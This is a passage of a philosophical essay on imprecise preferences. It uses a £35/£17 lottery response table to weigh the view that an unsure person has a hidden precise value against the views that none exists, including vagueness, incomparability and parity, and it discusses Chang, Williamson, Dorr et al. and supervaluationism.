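# Whether Imprecise Preferences Hide a True Value or Have None

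## Being unsure what one prefers, and why it is not indifference

A person has an imprecise preference when, asked to compare two options or price one, they give a range because they cannot settle on a single answer. Economists find such ranges when they ask people what a gamble is worth to them. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a person knows a good deal about two careers but still cannot rank them. There is a long disagreement about how to explain this. On one view, the person has a precise preference but does not know what it is. On other views, the person has no precise preference, because neither the person nor the options fix an exact ranking. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on somebody else's preferences, since an adviser can hope to estimate a hidden value only if there is one.

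Take a lottery that pays £35 with 60% probability and £17 otherwise. To make the odds concrete, an experimenter puts 100 numbered balls in a bag, and any number up to 60 wins the larger prize. A participant then gets a response table with 37 rows. Each row offers a sure sum of money in place of the lottery, from £17 in the top row to £35 in the bottom one, in steps of 50p. For each row the participant gives one of three answers: they are sure they prefer the lottery, they are sure they prefer the money, or they are not sure about their preference. One person fills it in like this:

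| Sure sum offered | Rows | Answer | Choice when made to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| £17 to £23 | 13 | sure they prefer the lottery | lottery |
| £23.50 and £24 | 2 | not sure | lottery |
| £24.50 to £26.50 | 5 | not sure | money |
| £27 to £35 | 17 | sure they prefer the money | money |

In the last column, the person has to make a choice even in the rows where they are unsure, because the experimenter will draw one row at random and give them whatever they chose in it. This person switches at £24, the highest sum they still turn down for the lottery.

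The £3 range from £23.50 to £26.50 is the person's *imprecision interval*, the range of amounts over which they say they are not sure whether they prefer the money or the lottery. The lottery pays £27.80 on average, so someone who would rather have a certain £27 is a little cautious about risk, which is common. The puzzle is whether the person values the lottery at some precise sum. Economists call this sum the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as a given lottery. They would normally take it from the point where the person switches between the lottery and the money, which here is £24, but that number may reflect only where the person drew a line when they had to draw one.

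### What a precise value would require

Standard decision theory guarantees a precise value by placing two requirements on preferences. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if a person likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, they like the first at least as much as the third. *Indifference*, in the strict sense used here, means valuing two options exactly equally, so that any improvement to one, however small, makes it preferred.

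If the person also prefers more money to less, at most one row of the table can be a case of indifference. Suppose they were indifferent between the lottery and £25, and also between the lottery and £25.50. By transitivity they would then be indifferent between £25 and £25.50, but they prefer the extra 50p. So for someone who meets both requirements, the table splits into a block of rows where they prefer the lottery and a block where they prefer the money, with at most one row of indifference between them. If the sums varied continuously, and preferences did not jump as they varied, the person would be indifferent at exactly one sum, called the certainty equivalent.

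The person in the example has seven unsure rows. At least six of them must be something other than indifference in the strict sense.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) made completeness and transitivity together the first postulate of his theory of decision. He then remarked that people have feelings of indecision that they may not want to equate with indifference, and that a theory could accommodate these feelings by treating some pairs of options as incomparable. He guessed that this approach would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

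Part of Savage's reason was that he wanted decisions between acts to determine what a person prefers, at least in principle, and he objected to introspective questions. On that approach, the "not sure" answers are disregarded and only the last column of the table remains. But someone with a precise certainty equivalent of, say, £24.20 would produce the same column, so one table of forced choices is not enough to distinguish that person from someone who is unsure. Savage also granted that someone who regards two acts as equivalent still has to pick one, and that nobody should treat the pick as significant. The switch at £24 may not be significant either.

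### The small-improvement argument

One cannot be indifferent to both £25 and £25.50. Philosophers call the general form of this observation the *small-improvement argument*, according to which two options are not equal if slightly improving one does not make it better than the other. The argument applies to the person with the response table as follows.

1. The person does not prefer £25 to the lottery, and does not prefer the lottery to £25.
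2. The person prefers £25.50 to £25.
3. The person does not prefer £25.50 to the lottery.
4. If the person were indifferent between £25 and the lottery, either could stand in for the other in any comparison. Since they prefer £25.50 to £25, they would then prefer £25.50 to the lottery.
5. They do not, so they are not indifferent between £25 and the lottery.
6. So they neither prefer one of the two nor are indifferent between them, and completeness fails.

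The rule that equally good options can stand in for one another in any comparison comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls it the substitutability of equality. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she uses it to show that equality and the other premises cannot all be true. The rule is not a matter of logic alone, as Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* against an earlier presentation that wrote the relation with an equals sign. Two options can be equally good without being identical, so it is a substantive claim that they are interchangeable in every further comparison. That claim already includes the part of transitivity on which the argument depends.

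The same is true of improvements larger than 50p. The person is as unsure about £26.50 as about £23.50, so even an extra £3, more than a tenth of the sum, does not settle which option they prefer. If the two options were exactly equal to them, an extra penny would settle it.

The table records that the person was *not sure* what they preferred, but the argument's premises require that they *do not prefer* either option. Someone who left the oven on can be unsure whether they did, and perhaps someone with a preference can be unsure of it in the same way. Most of the dispute is about whether being unsure what one prefers means having no preference.

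The best-known example uses careers instead of money. In a 1986 book summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and the two do not seem equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly improved version of the legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Chang has given a similar case in which $1,000 of extra salary for the lawyer does not settle the choice between law and philosophy.

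Raz's case concerns which career *is better*, whereas the lottery concerns which option a person *prefers*. A person could easily be mistaken about the value of a career, but it is less obvious how they could be mistaken about what they want. Raz's case also needs more care over what counts as an improvement. Adding a free beach holiday to the legal job proves nothing if the holiday has no bearing on which job is better as a career. Chang therefore insists on comparing the options in the same respect in every premise, and she calls that respect the covering consideration. In the response table, one of the options is already a sum of money, so an extra 50p is plainly an improvement of the relevant kind.

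The argument began as Savage's test for indifference. If a person is indifferent between two acts, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either one should make them prefer it. Savage did not use the test against completeness, and he admitted that it begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

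Ronald de Sousa used this reasoning to argue for incomparability in 1974, in a passage Raleigh quotes. De Sousa imagines a woman who appears indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. He raises the offer to $1,500, expecting a clear preference, and does not get one. He notes that her attitudes, if described as indifference, violate the transitivity of indifference, and says he would rather call the alternatives incomparable. Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the reasoning to values in the 1980s. Chang later named the argument and denied that it establishes incomparability.

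De Sousa's remark suggests that someone who wants to keep completeness can give up transitivity instead. They can say that the person is indifferent between the lottery and £25, and between the lottery and £25.50, but still prefers £25.50 to £25. Raleigh sets this out as a "reverse" argument with the same opening premises, and concludes that the usual version by itself gives no reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. That seems right, and it is a fair complaint against textbooks that present the usualargument as a quick refutation of completeness.

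Using a looser definition of indifference does less to support the claim that the person has a precise value. Someone who is "indifferent" in this looser sense between the lottery and each of seven different sums has no single sum that the lottery is worth to them. The looser relation is also not strict indifference, because improving one option does not make the person prefer it. So if the opening premises are true, the person has no certainty equivalent in this interval, whichever requirement one abandons.

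### Where each account accepts or resists the argument

According to the *ignorance account*, a precise ranking exists but the person does not know it. Its defenders reply that nobody knows all the argument's premises to be true, and that at least one must be false. Suppose the lottery is worth exactly £26 to the person. Then they prefer it to £25, even if they say they are unsure, so it is false that they prefer neither. If it is worth £24.80, they prefer both £25 and £25.50 to the lottery. Only if it is worth exactly £25 do they prefer neither £25 nor the lottery, and in that case they do prefer £25.50 to the lottery. Every possible value makes at least one premise false, yet any value within the interval is compatible with a sincere "not sure". Donald Regan argued along these lines in 1989. As Raleigh reports it, Regan held that a fully rational person could never be justified in judging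 all the premises true together, and ought to judge only that they are uncertain which relation holds.

Chang answers with a choice of dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and judging only by your taste right now, neither is better than the other. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier than before but still not tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that you aren't missing any information, because you have first-personal authority, meaning that your own judgement settles, within a margin of error, what tastes better to you. If someone worries that the improvement from the cream falls within that margin, she suggests adding more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than it was.

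The extra cream does not fully answer the worry, which was about how finely a person can compare either pie with the sorbet. It guarantees only that the improved pie beats the plain one. Similarly, a person can be certain that £26.50 beats £23.50 and still misjudge where between them the lottery belongs. The reply therefore depends mainly on the claim about authority. If a person's judgement settles what they prefer, there is no further fact for them to be ignorant of, but if it is only a report of what they prefer, the ignorance account remains possible.

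Defenders of the *vagueness account* object to the same premises for a different reason. They hold that it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. The standard comparison is with the word "bald": some people are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for those in between even an exact count of hairs would not settle the matter. Likewise, the lottery is clearly worth more than £23 and less than £27 to this person, but nothing determines where between those sums its value lies. If the line is drawn at £24, £25.50 is better than the lottery; if it is drawn at £26, £25.50 is worse. Philosophers call each admissible way of making the ranking precise a *sharpening*. Since "the person does not prefer £25.50 to the lottery" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, it is not determinately true, so an argument cannot rely on it as a premise. The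 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wasserman, Klocksiem and Gustafsson among those who have argued that the small-improvement argument leaves this possibility open.

Chang rather quickly rejects vagueness as an explanation of hard choices. She thinks indeterminacy in our words is the wrong kind of thing to make a choice hard. She also thinks that indeterminacy of any kind would make it rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, so the choice would no longer be hard. This has some force for a choice of career, but much less for the response table, where picking an arbitrary figure between £23.50 and £26.50 seems perfectly sensible.

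The remaining accounts accept the premises and the conclusion that the options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. These accounts disagree about whether the options stand in some other positive value relation. Some philosophers hold that they don't, which makes the options *incomparable*. James Griffin and Parfit proposed that the options are roughly equal, and Chang proposed that they are on a par. Both relations are meant to allow options to be comparable without being exactly equal.

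The vagueness, incomparability, rough equality and parity accounts differ a good deal, but on each of them the person in the example has no precise preference to discover. Together they can be called the *no-hidden-ranking accounts*. The vagueness account belongs in this group even though its defenders reject the small-improvement argument, so a successful objection to that argument would not by itself show that a hidden value exists. Either ignorance or vagueness could still explain the example.

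### What the person may be unsure of

A person who ticks "not sure" may be unsure of facts about the options, of what they prefer at the moment, or of what they would prefer if they thought about it properly. The response table does not separate these cases.

People often make choices without knowing all the relevant facts. Someone deciding between law and music may not know whether the orchestra will keep its funding or whether they will get on with their partners at the firm. Savage dealt with this kind of ignorance by building it into the description of the choice. His example is a cook who is about to add a possibly rotten egg to an omelette and does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil it. The cook should consider four possible states of the world, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, rather than only two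 (egg good, egg rotten). The cook's preferences among the possible outcomes can be perfectly precise throughout, and the cook's uncertainty is about the facts, so more information would help.

The lottery does not seem to have this problem, because the person knows both prizes and the number of winning balls. They do not know which ball they will draw, but a certainty equivalent is the price of the lottery with that risk included.

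Still, a person can read "60%" and have only a rough sense of what it means. In *Preference Cloud Theory*, Bayrak and Hey attribute imprecise preferences to this vague understanding of numerical probabilities, and use it to explain why people sometimes reverse their preferences between gambles. Suppose, for illustration, that the person treats 60% as anything from 55% to 65%. The average payout of the lottery then ranges from £26.90 to £28.70. This spread of £1.80 is more than half the width of the imprecision interval, and it comes entirely from uncertainty about the option, so nothing about the person's tastes need be hidden or missing.

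A person can also know all the relevant facts about two options and still be unsure which they now prefer. For example, someone may believe they have no preference between two flats, then notice that they feel relieved when the agent calls to say one is no longer available. It is natural, though not necessary, to say that they preferred the other flat all along. A *latent preference* is a precise preference of this kind, which is supposed to lie behind a person's answers whether or not they know it.

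The preference a person would have after reflection may not exist yet. Imagine that the person with the response table spends an hour thinking about how a draw of £17 would feel, and comes back with a firm £25. They may have discovered what the lottery was already worth to them, or they may have formed a value while thinking. If they would have come back with £26 after thinking about the good outcome first, it is hard to maintain that £25 was already their value. A person might also have a definite value of £24 now that an hour's thought would change. So anyone who claims to have found a person's true value has to say whether they mean the value the person has now or the one reflection would produce, and, if the latter, what kind of reflection.

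Only the last two possibilities, an unnoticed present preference and a preference that reflection would bring out, involve a hidden preference. A person who lacks facts may have no hidden preference, and will answer firmly once given them. Chang's dessert is therefore a better test than Raz's careers. The taster has both plates in front of them, whereas a would-be clarinettist may be unsure because of what they cannot foresee.

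Whether someone can have a hidden preference also depends on how preference is defined. Raleigh notes that economists mostly equate it with actual choice, while others equate it with hypothetical choice, and still others with a mental state that causes and explains choices. One review he cites counted thirty definitions. If preference is actual choice, the person preferred the lottery to £24 and £24.50 to the lottery, and has nothing further to be unsure about. If it is a mental state, they could have it without recognising it. If it is hypothetical choice, the answer depends on the circumstances one imagines.

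The word "imprecision" is used at least as broadly. Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, surveyed the literature because the term seemed to mean different things to different people. They found vagueness, incompleteness, randomness, unsureness, indecisiveness and thick indifference curves, some of them theoretical constructs and some empirical. Several of these are distinct in the response table. Unsureness is what the person reports in the middle rows, while randomness would show up if they filled in the same table next week and switched at £25.50. Either can occur without the other, since an unsure person might always fall back on £24 out of habit and a confident one might give a different number each time.

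Incompleteness is a claim about the preferences themselves, and neither a person's report of being unsure nor variation in their choices establishes it. Economists can instead represent imprecision with thick indifference curves, which keep completeness but give up transitivity by treating a whole range of sums as equivalent to a lottery. When a researcher finds that imprecise preferences are common, it therefore matters what the experiment measured. For example, we would expect a person's switch point to move from one week to the next if they had no precise value, but also if they had one and made mistakes.

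## The ignorance account: a precise preference the person cannot detect

According to the ignorance account, the person with the response table could have a precise value for the lottery, say £24.80, but be able to judge it only roughly. Similarly, a suitcase has an exact weight, but someone who lifts it might judge it to be "about 20 kilos" without being able to rule out 19 or 21. On this account, the seven "not sure" rows would reflect only how roughly the person can judge the value.

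### A value read with error

A simple model shows how this could work. Call the true value *v*. When the person thinks about the lottery, they get an impression of what it is worth to them, a reading *r*, which equals *v* plus an error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The person knows how large their errors tend to be and has no other information about *v*. For any sure sum *p*, the chance, as they see it, that the lottery is worth more to them than *p* is

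Φ((*r* − *p*) / σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If this chance is above 95%, they say they are sure they prefer the lottery. If it is below 5%, they say they are sure they prefer the money. In between, they say they are not sure.

Let σ be £1, and let today's reading be £25, which is 20p too high. The model then gives these answers around the middle of the table:

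| Sure sum offered | Chance the lottery is worth more | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| £23 | 98% | sure they prefer the lottery |
| £23.50 | 93% | not sure |
| £24 | 84% | not sure |
| £24.50 | 69% | not sure |
| £25 | 50% | not sure |
| £25.50 | 31% | not sure |
| £26 | 16% | not sure |
| £26.50 | 7% | not sure |
| £27 | 2% | sure they prefer the money |

These and the other 28 rows match the person's actual answers. The person is unsure about every sum within 1.645 standard deviations of the reading, from £23.36 to £26.64. The true value is also in that range, though not at its centre.

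The width of the range also depends on how sure the person wants to be before stating a preference. Someone with the same reading who insisted on 99% certainty would tick "not sure" in nine rows, despite knowing just as much about *v*. So a wide imprecision interval may come from caution about answering as well as poor knowledge.

The forced choices fit less well. The lottery is probably worth more than £24.50 to this person, yet they took the money at that price. Perhaps they lean towards certain money when unsure, or perhaps they took a fresh reading of the lottery's value when they had to choose, and it came out between £24 and £24.50. Repeating the exercise would help to separate these explanations. Someone who leans towards certain money should keep switching below the middle of their unsure rows, whereas someone who takes a fresh reading each time should sometimes switch above it.

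The model also predicts that more information will narrow the interval if it removes a source of error. If a person with only a rough sense of what 60% means practised drawing balls from the bag, σ might fall from £1 to 50p, and the range of sums they are unsure about would halve to about £1.64. Someone who already understands the odds perfectly would gain nothing from the practice, because their errors come from judging their own preference.

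Longer thought should also help, up to a point. If each bout of thinking gives a new reading with an independent error, averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*, so four readings bring it down to 50p. But the errors may have a common cause. The person might, without realising it, always picture a draw of £17 too vividly, so that every reading comes out low. Averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share. If shared errors make up half the variance (σ squared), more thinking shrinks the range from £3.29 towards £2.33 but never below it.

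If the person fills in the table again next week, the interval should stay about the same width but its centre should move. With independent errors, two readings would differ by £1.13 on average, and over many weeks they would scatter around £24.80. A person's switching points should also move most for the lotteries with wide intervals, because both depend on σ. The person should become surer if they see their tables from earlier weeks, because each table is evidence about *v*. Without a hidden value, they would have much less reason to defer to their old answers.

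However, a good fit would not show that *v* exists. The same curve could fit someone who has no precise value, in which case *v* would be only the average of that person's impressions.

### Ignorance that reflection cannot remove

So far the person is like anyone with a poor instrument, who could get a better one. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends a stronger view, *epistemicism* about hard choices. On this view, either one option is better or the two are equally good, and the choice is hard because the chooser cannot find out which. Schulz argues that people have only a limited ability to tell things apart and to reflect on them, so we should not expect them always to know how two options compare. Schulz also uses a form of argument from the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

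In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson asks whether there are any conditions that people can always know they are in, which he calls *luminous*. Feeling cold looks like a good candidate. Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that they notice no change from one moment to the next, though by noon they feel hot. At some moment they feel cold for the last time. A moment later they will be almost exactly as confident that they feel cold, and they will be wrong. Being right at the last cold moment is therefore partly luck. Williamson holds that knowledge requires more reliability than that, so at that moment the person feels cold but is in no position to know it.

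The same reasoning applies to the lottery.

1. The person prefers the lottery to £17, since £17 is the least it can pay.
2. Suppose preferences are luminous, so that whenever the person prefers the lottery to some sum, they are in a position to know it.
3. If they are in a position to know that they prefer the lottery to some sum, they also prefer it to that sum plus a penny. Otherwise they would be almost as confident one penny further on, and wrong.
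4. So if they prefer the lottery to any sum, they prefer it to the next penny up. After 1,800 steps, they prefer the lottery to £35.
5. But £35 is the most the lottery can pay, and nobody prefers a 60% chance of it to the certainty. So preferences are not luminous.

The person can easily tell £24.79 from £24.80, but they cannot feel the difference a penny makes to how much they want the lottery compared with the money. Step 3 depends on this inability. If the lottery is worth £24.80 to them, they prefer it to £24.79 without being in a position to know that they do. Reflection might give them a finer sense of what they want, but unless that sense became perfect, the same argument would apply with smaller steps.

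This establishes less than an epistemicist needs to explain the response table. The argument guarantees a gap of about a penny between having a preference and knowing it, whereas the imprecision interval is £3 wide. For ignorance to explain the whole interval, the person must be unable to notice that £26.50 is £1.70 more than the lottery is worth to them. That may be true, but it depends on how finely people can discriminate, which Williamson's argument does not settle. Schulz extends epistemicism to moral decisions, especially close ones. Chang's lawyer is harder to explain in this way. An extra $1,000 of salary does not decide the lawyer's choice, so the epistemicist has to say that the two options are too close for the lawyer to tell which is better, even after a noticeable improvement to one.

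Still, Williamson's argument removes one reason for thinking that no preference exists. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2021) uses it to explain why people find the small-improvement argument convincing. People often look for a preference between two cuisines for dinner and don't find one. Someone who assumes that preferences are luminous will conclude from this that they have no preference.

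### Sharp boundaries that nobody can locate

A defender of the vagueness account could accept Williamson's reasoning and still say that nothing settles which penny is the last at which the person prefers the lottery. Williamson's answer is that vague words have exact boundaries. His view, *epistemicism about vagueness*, implies that if a man loses his hair one strand at a time, "he is bald" becomes true at some exact number of hairs, and nobody can know that number.

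In a 2018 discussion of the small-improvement argument, Flanigan and Halstead argue that if hard comparisons are borderline cases of vague words such as "better", and if vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, then the options are comparable. On this view, we wrongly think the options have no ranking because we don't know what it is.

The conclusion does not follow immediately, because someone could hold that the unknowable boundaries enclose a range of sums that are incomparable with the lottery. The lottery would be better than any sum below an unknown boundary near £23.50, and the money would be better above another unknown boundary near £26.50. Between those boundaries, neither option would be better and they would not be equally good.

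One of Flanigan and Halstead's objections to such a zone is that it rules out exact equality. If the lottery is exactly as good as £25, then £25.50 is better than the lottery and £24.50 is worse, which leaves no room for a zone of incomparability. Someone who believes in the zone must therefore say that nothing inside it is exactly equal to the lottery, but people do not seem entitled to be certain of that. This objection is not strong when the options are sums of money. In the noisy-reading model, the chance that the lottery is worth £25 to the nearest penny is only about 0.4%, so on the ignorance account, too, someone can be almost certain that the two are not equal.

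Their other objection, which is better, concerns two musicians, one who only just counts as creative and one who only just fails to. Anyone who is creative is more creative than anyone who is not, so the first musician is more creative, even though the two are as hard to compare as any pair could be. The supposed zone of incomparability would therefore contain pairs in which one option ranks above the other.

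Flanigan and Halstead add that rival views also have sharp boundaries. The person in the example is sure at £23 and unsure at £23.50, and may find it just as hard to say where between those sums their doubt begins. If one option stops being better than another and the two become on a par, that change must also happen at some point.

This account depends on epistemicism about vagueness, which Flanigan and Halstead assume without defending. Many people cannot believe that our use of "bald" picks out an exact number of hairs, and it is no easier to see how our use of "prefer" could pick out an exact number of pence.

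### Options a person has not experienced

For some choices, people are ignorant for the more ordinary reason that they have never experienced the options. The standard example, in The Philosophers' Magazine's *the problem of transformative experience*, is the durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Someone who has never eaten one cannot decide whether to try it by imagining the taste. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which tends to change people's preferences and plans. L. A. Paul, the philosopher who developed the idea in 2014, calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about.

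Villiger argued in 2022 that ignorance can make a choice hard, and that Raz's choice between careers in law and music may be an example. If becoming a musician would be transformative, a person cannot work out in advance how good it would be for them, so they cannot rank it against law. They can try asking musicians, or listing the ways it might turn out and giving each a probability. Villiger accepts that such methods sometimes work, and claims only that where they fail, ignorance can be what makes the choice hard.

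This seems right about careers, but it does not explain the lottery case, since the person knows what it is like to have £17 or £35. It also does not quite support a latent preference. If a musical career would change what someone wants, their ignorance is partly about what they will want later, and they may have no precise preference about the career now.

### Arguments that a ranking must exist

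Some philosophers have argued directly that there must always be a ranking. In 1997, Regan appealed to the requirements of practical reason to argue this for goodness in G. E. Moore's sense. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher, took goodness to be a single unanalysable property. Even if Regan is right about goodness, a particular person's preferences may still be incomplete.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue instead from how comparative words work. If Sue doesn't admire Gandhi as much as she admires Martin Luther King, it seems to follow that she admires King more. But if her admiration for the two could be incomparable, the first statement could be true and the second false. Since such inferences seem valid for any comparative, Dorr and colleagues conclude that whenever a comparative applies to two things, either one ranks higher or they rank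 equally.

An opponent might reply that people say "not as much as" only when they already take two things to be comparable. But other inferences seem just as good without that assumption. Someone who likes broccoli but not chocolate can conclude that they like broccoli more without first checking that the two are comparable.

Dorr and colleagues get from liking to preference by adding that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. It does sound contradictory to say that someone likes the vanilla more than the chocolate but doesn't prefer it. It follows that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. By the same reasoning, everyone has transitive preferences, so nobody has ever preferred A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. This is hard to believe, since people sometimes choose in that pattern. Dorr and colleagues reply that a disposition to choose something is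 not the same as a preference for it. But the less closely preference is tied to choice, the less it helps anyone predict what people will do.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the lottery is worth more to the person than £25, less, or exactly the same, not that anything settles which. On some theories of vagueness, an "either ... or" statement can be true while it is indeterminate which part is true. A man with thinning hair, for example, is either bald or not bald, but it may be indeterminate which. Dorr and colleagues use vagueness to explain away apparent cases of incomparability. When people say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny, they probably mean that neither is *definitely* funnier and that they aren't *definitely* equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists these arguments separately from the view that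 options only seem incommensurable because we know too little. A person could have complete preferences in this sense without having a determinate value for the lottery, such as £24.80, to discover.

### Chang's objections

Chang argues that some choices are hard even though the chooser isn't ignorant of anything. In *Hard Choices* she extends her point about first-personal authority from desserts to pain. If you are choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, you have authority over which hurts more, and you might judge that neither hurts more but that they aren't equally painful either.

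The noisy-reading model already allows for a margin of error, so the objection depends on Chang's claim that a person's judgement settles what tastes better or hurts more. Dorr and colleagues point out that "I prefer vanilla to chocolate although I'm not sure it's better" makes sense, so preferring something is not the same as judging it better. Chang's claim is more plausible in her narrower case, which concerns only how things taste now. But even then, tasters often take another spoonful before answering, and they seem to be trying to find something out. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), Chang admits that her grounds are not conclusive and that cases of first-personal authority may be only exceptions.

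Chang's other objection is meant to cover the rest. She argues that in some hard choices people can be *practically certain* that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. If so, they are not missing anything they need to know. Suppose you wonder on your way to work whether you turned off the kitchen lights. You are practically certain that you did if you are confident enough that going back would be irrational, even if you don't know for certain. How much confidence this takes depends on what is at stake, so you would need far more if you were wondering whether you had left a baby in a hot car.

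The epistemicist can accept half of this. At £25, the person in the model can be practically certain that the lottery and the money are not exactly equal, since they are so unlikely to match to the nearest penny. But the person can't be practically certain that neither is better, because they give even odds to each being better. They can be certain only that they can't tell which is. If someone does become confident that neither is better, the epistemicist has to say that they have mistaken failing to find a preference for discovering that they have none. This counts against epistemicism, because many people who have thought carefully about such choices would have to be making the same mistake.

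Chang also argues that if we could never know the relevant facts, agonising over hard choices would be pointless, and we might as well toss a coin. But thinking can narrow the range of doubt without eliminating it. If the lottery is worth £24.80, choosing it over £26 costs the person £1.20, while choosing it over £25 costs only 20p. It is worth thinking long enough to avoid the larger mistake, and after that the person could toss a coin. Tossing a coin between careers is less comfortable, because what remains unknown could still matter a great deal.

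### What would make £24.80 the true value

These replies all assume that the person has a value to be ignorant of. The suitcase has one right weight because of its mass, which does not depend on anybody's impressions. Defenders of the ignorance account need something in the person that makes the lottery worth £24.80 to them rather than £25.10.

The precise value might consist in the person's dispositions to choose. If they faced the same choice many times, they would take the lottery half the time at some sum, and that sum could be the lottery's value to them. In the noisy-reading model this sum is exactly *v*, provided the person does not lean towards either option when in doubt. Dorr and colleagues discuss a similar definition, on which people prefer whichever option they are more disposed to choose, but they doubt that preference is so closely tied to behaviour. An observer could in principle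 work out such a value from the person's choices, even if the person could not report it.

A person's dispositions depend on how the question is asked. The halfway sum might be £24.80 when the rows of the table run upwards and £25.10 when they run downwards, and some fact would have to make one order the right one. A similar problem arises if the person takes the money at £24.50 because they lean towards certainty. Under a definition based on choices, this leaning is part of what the lottery is worth to them, but it could equally be a habit that interferes with their choosing what they want.

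A quantity in the brain, such as the strength of a signal that drives the choice, would be closer to the suitcase's mass. It would also explain how a person could misread their own value. But brain signals are not measured in money, so a researcher would have to find the sum whose signal matched the lottery's. If the signals fluctuated, the matching sum would too, and its average over a minute could easily differ by 30p from its average over a month. People might also use one signal when they choose and another when they name a price, and the researcher would need a reason to treat one of them as the value.

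The remaining candidate is what the person would say after ideal reflection. Chang describes a range of standards for choice, from the advice of a god-like adviser who knows everything and has the best possible sensibilities to whatever the person would pick as they are now. The adviser might say £24.80, but that figure might have little to do with what this person wants. If whatever they pick is right, there is nothing for them to be wrong about. Any standard in between needs a rule about how much reflection to require, and two sensible rules could give £24.80 and £25.10. Even after ideal reflection, the person might still give a range.

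For a small lottery, the dispositional answer is the most promising, because anyone can test it by offering the same choice in different ways. If different procedures kept giving sums within a few pence of each other, it would be reasonable to say they all measure one value imperfectly. If the sums kept differing by a pound, £24.80 would only describe how the person responds to one way of asking.

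## The vagueness account: no settled fact about which option ranks higher

Suppose a person values a lottery at £24.80 when asked one way, £25.10 when asked another way, and £25.60 after an hour's reflection. According to the vagueness account, nothing settles which figure is right, whereas a defender of the ignorance account has to say which one is. On the vagueness account, each figure is an acceptable way of making "what the lottery is worth to this person" exact, and nothing in the person's mind or the meaning of the words favours one over the others.

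### Borderline cases and sharpenings

A *borderline case* of a word is something to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Words with borderline cases lack sharp boundaries, which leads to a puzzle called the *sorites*, after the Greek for "heap". One grain of sand is not a heap, and it seems that adding a single grain never turns something into a heap. But applying that rule repeatedly implies that a million grains are not a heap either.

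Comparisons can be vague too. *How It All Relates* (Andersson 2017) gives the example of "balder than". How bald someone is depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and how they are spread over the scalp, and nobody has fixed exact weights for these. So it may be indeterminate which of two thinning men is balder, even if everyone agrees on the facts about their hair.

Andersson relies on *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. An admissible sharpening must respect the clear cases and the obvious connections between cases. For example, no admissible sharpening of "tall" counts one man as tall and a taller man as not tall.

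Suppose the admissible sharpenings give the lottery every value from £23.25 to £26.75. Three of them are enough to show what happens when the person compares it with a sure £25:

| Statement | If the lottery is worth £24 | If it is worth £25 | If it is worth £26 | Over all sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 is better than the lottery | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| £25 is exactly as good as the lottery | false | true | false | indeterminate |
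| £25 is worse than the lottery | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| £25 is better, worse or exactly as good | true | true | true | determinately true |

The same pattern holds in all seven unsure rows of the response table. On every sharpening, the lottery is better than £23, and £27 is better than the lottery.

A simpler account gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, but Andersson points out that this has odd results. Suppose "the lottery is better than £25" is true to degree 0.5, and so is its denial, while "the lottery is better than £25.20" is true to degree 0.4. On a common version of the theory, "the lottery is not better than £25 but is better than £25.20" is then true to degree 0.4, although it is plainly false. Supervaluationism correctly counts the statement as false, because it is false on every sharpening.

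Supervaluationism has an odd consequence. "There is an exact sum that the lottery is worth" is determinately true, because it is true on every sharpening, even though no particular sum is determinately what the lottery is worth. Bertil Rolf objected that this changes the meaning of "there is". Andersson admits to having no answer, but keeps the theory because its rivals seem to have worse problems. So a defender of the vagueness account can agree that the lottery has an exact value and still deny that anyone could find it. An opponent has to claim that some particular sum is determinately the right one.

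The limits of £23.25 and £26.75 are themselves too exact to be believable. Andersson answers that "admissible" is also vague. Six feet is an admissible cutoff for "tall" and five feet is not, but no height in between marks the point where cutoffs become admissible.

### Vague desires and unsettled weights

A person's preferences can be indeterminate because one of their desires is vague, or because nothing settles how much weight each desire has. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson draws the corresponding distinction for comparisons in general.

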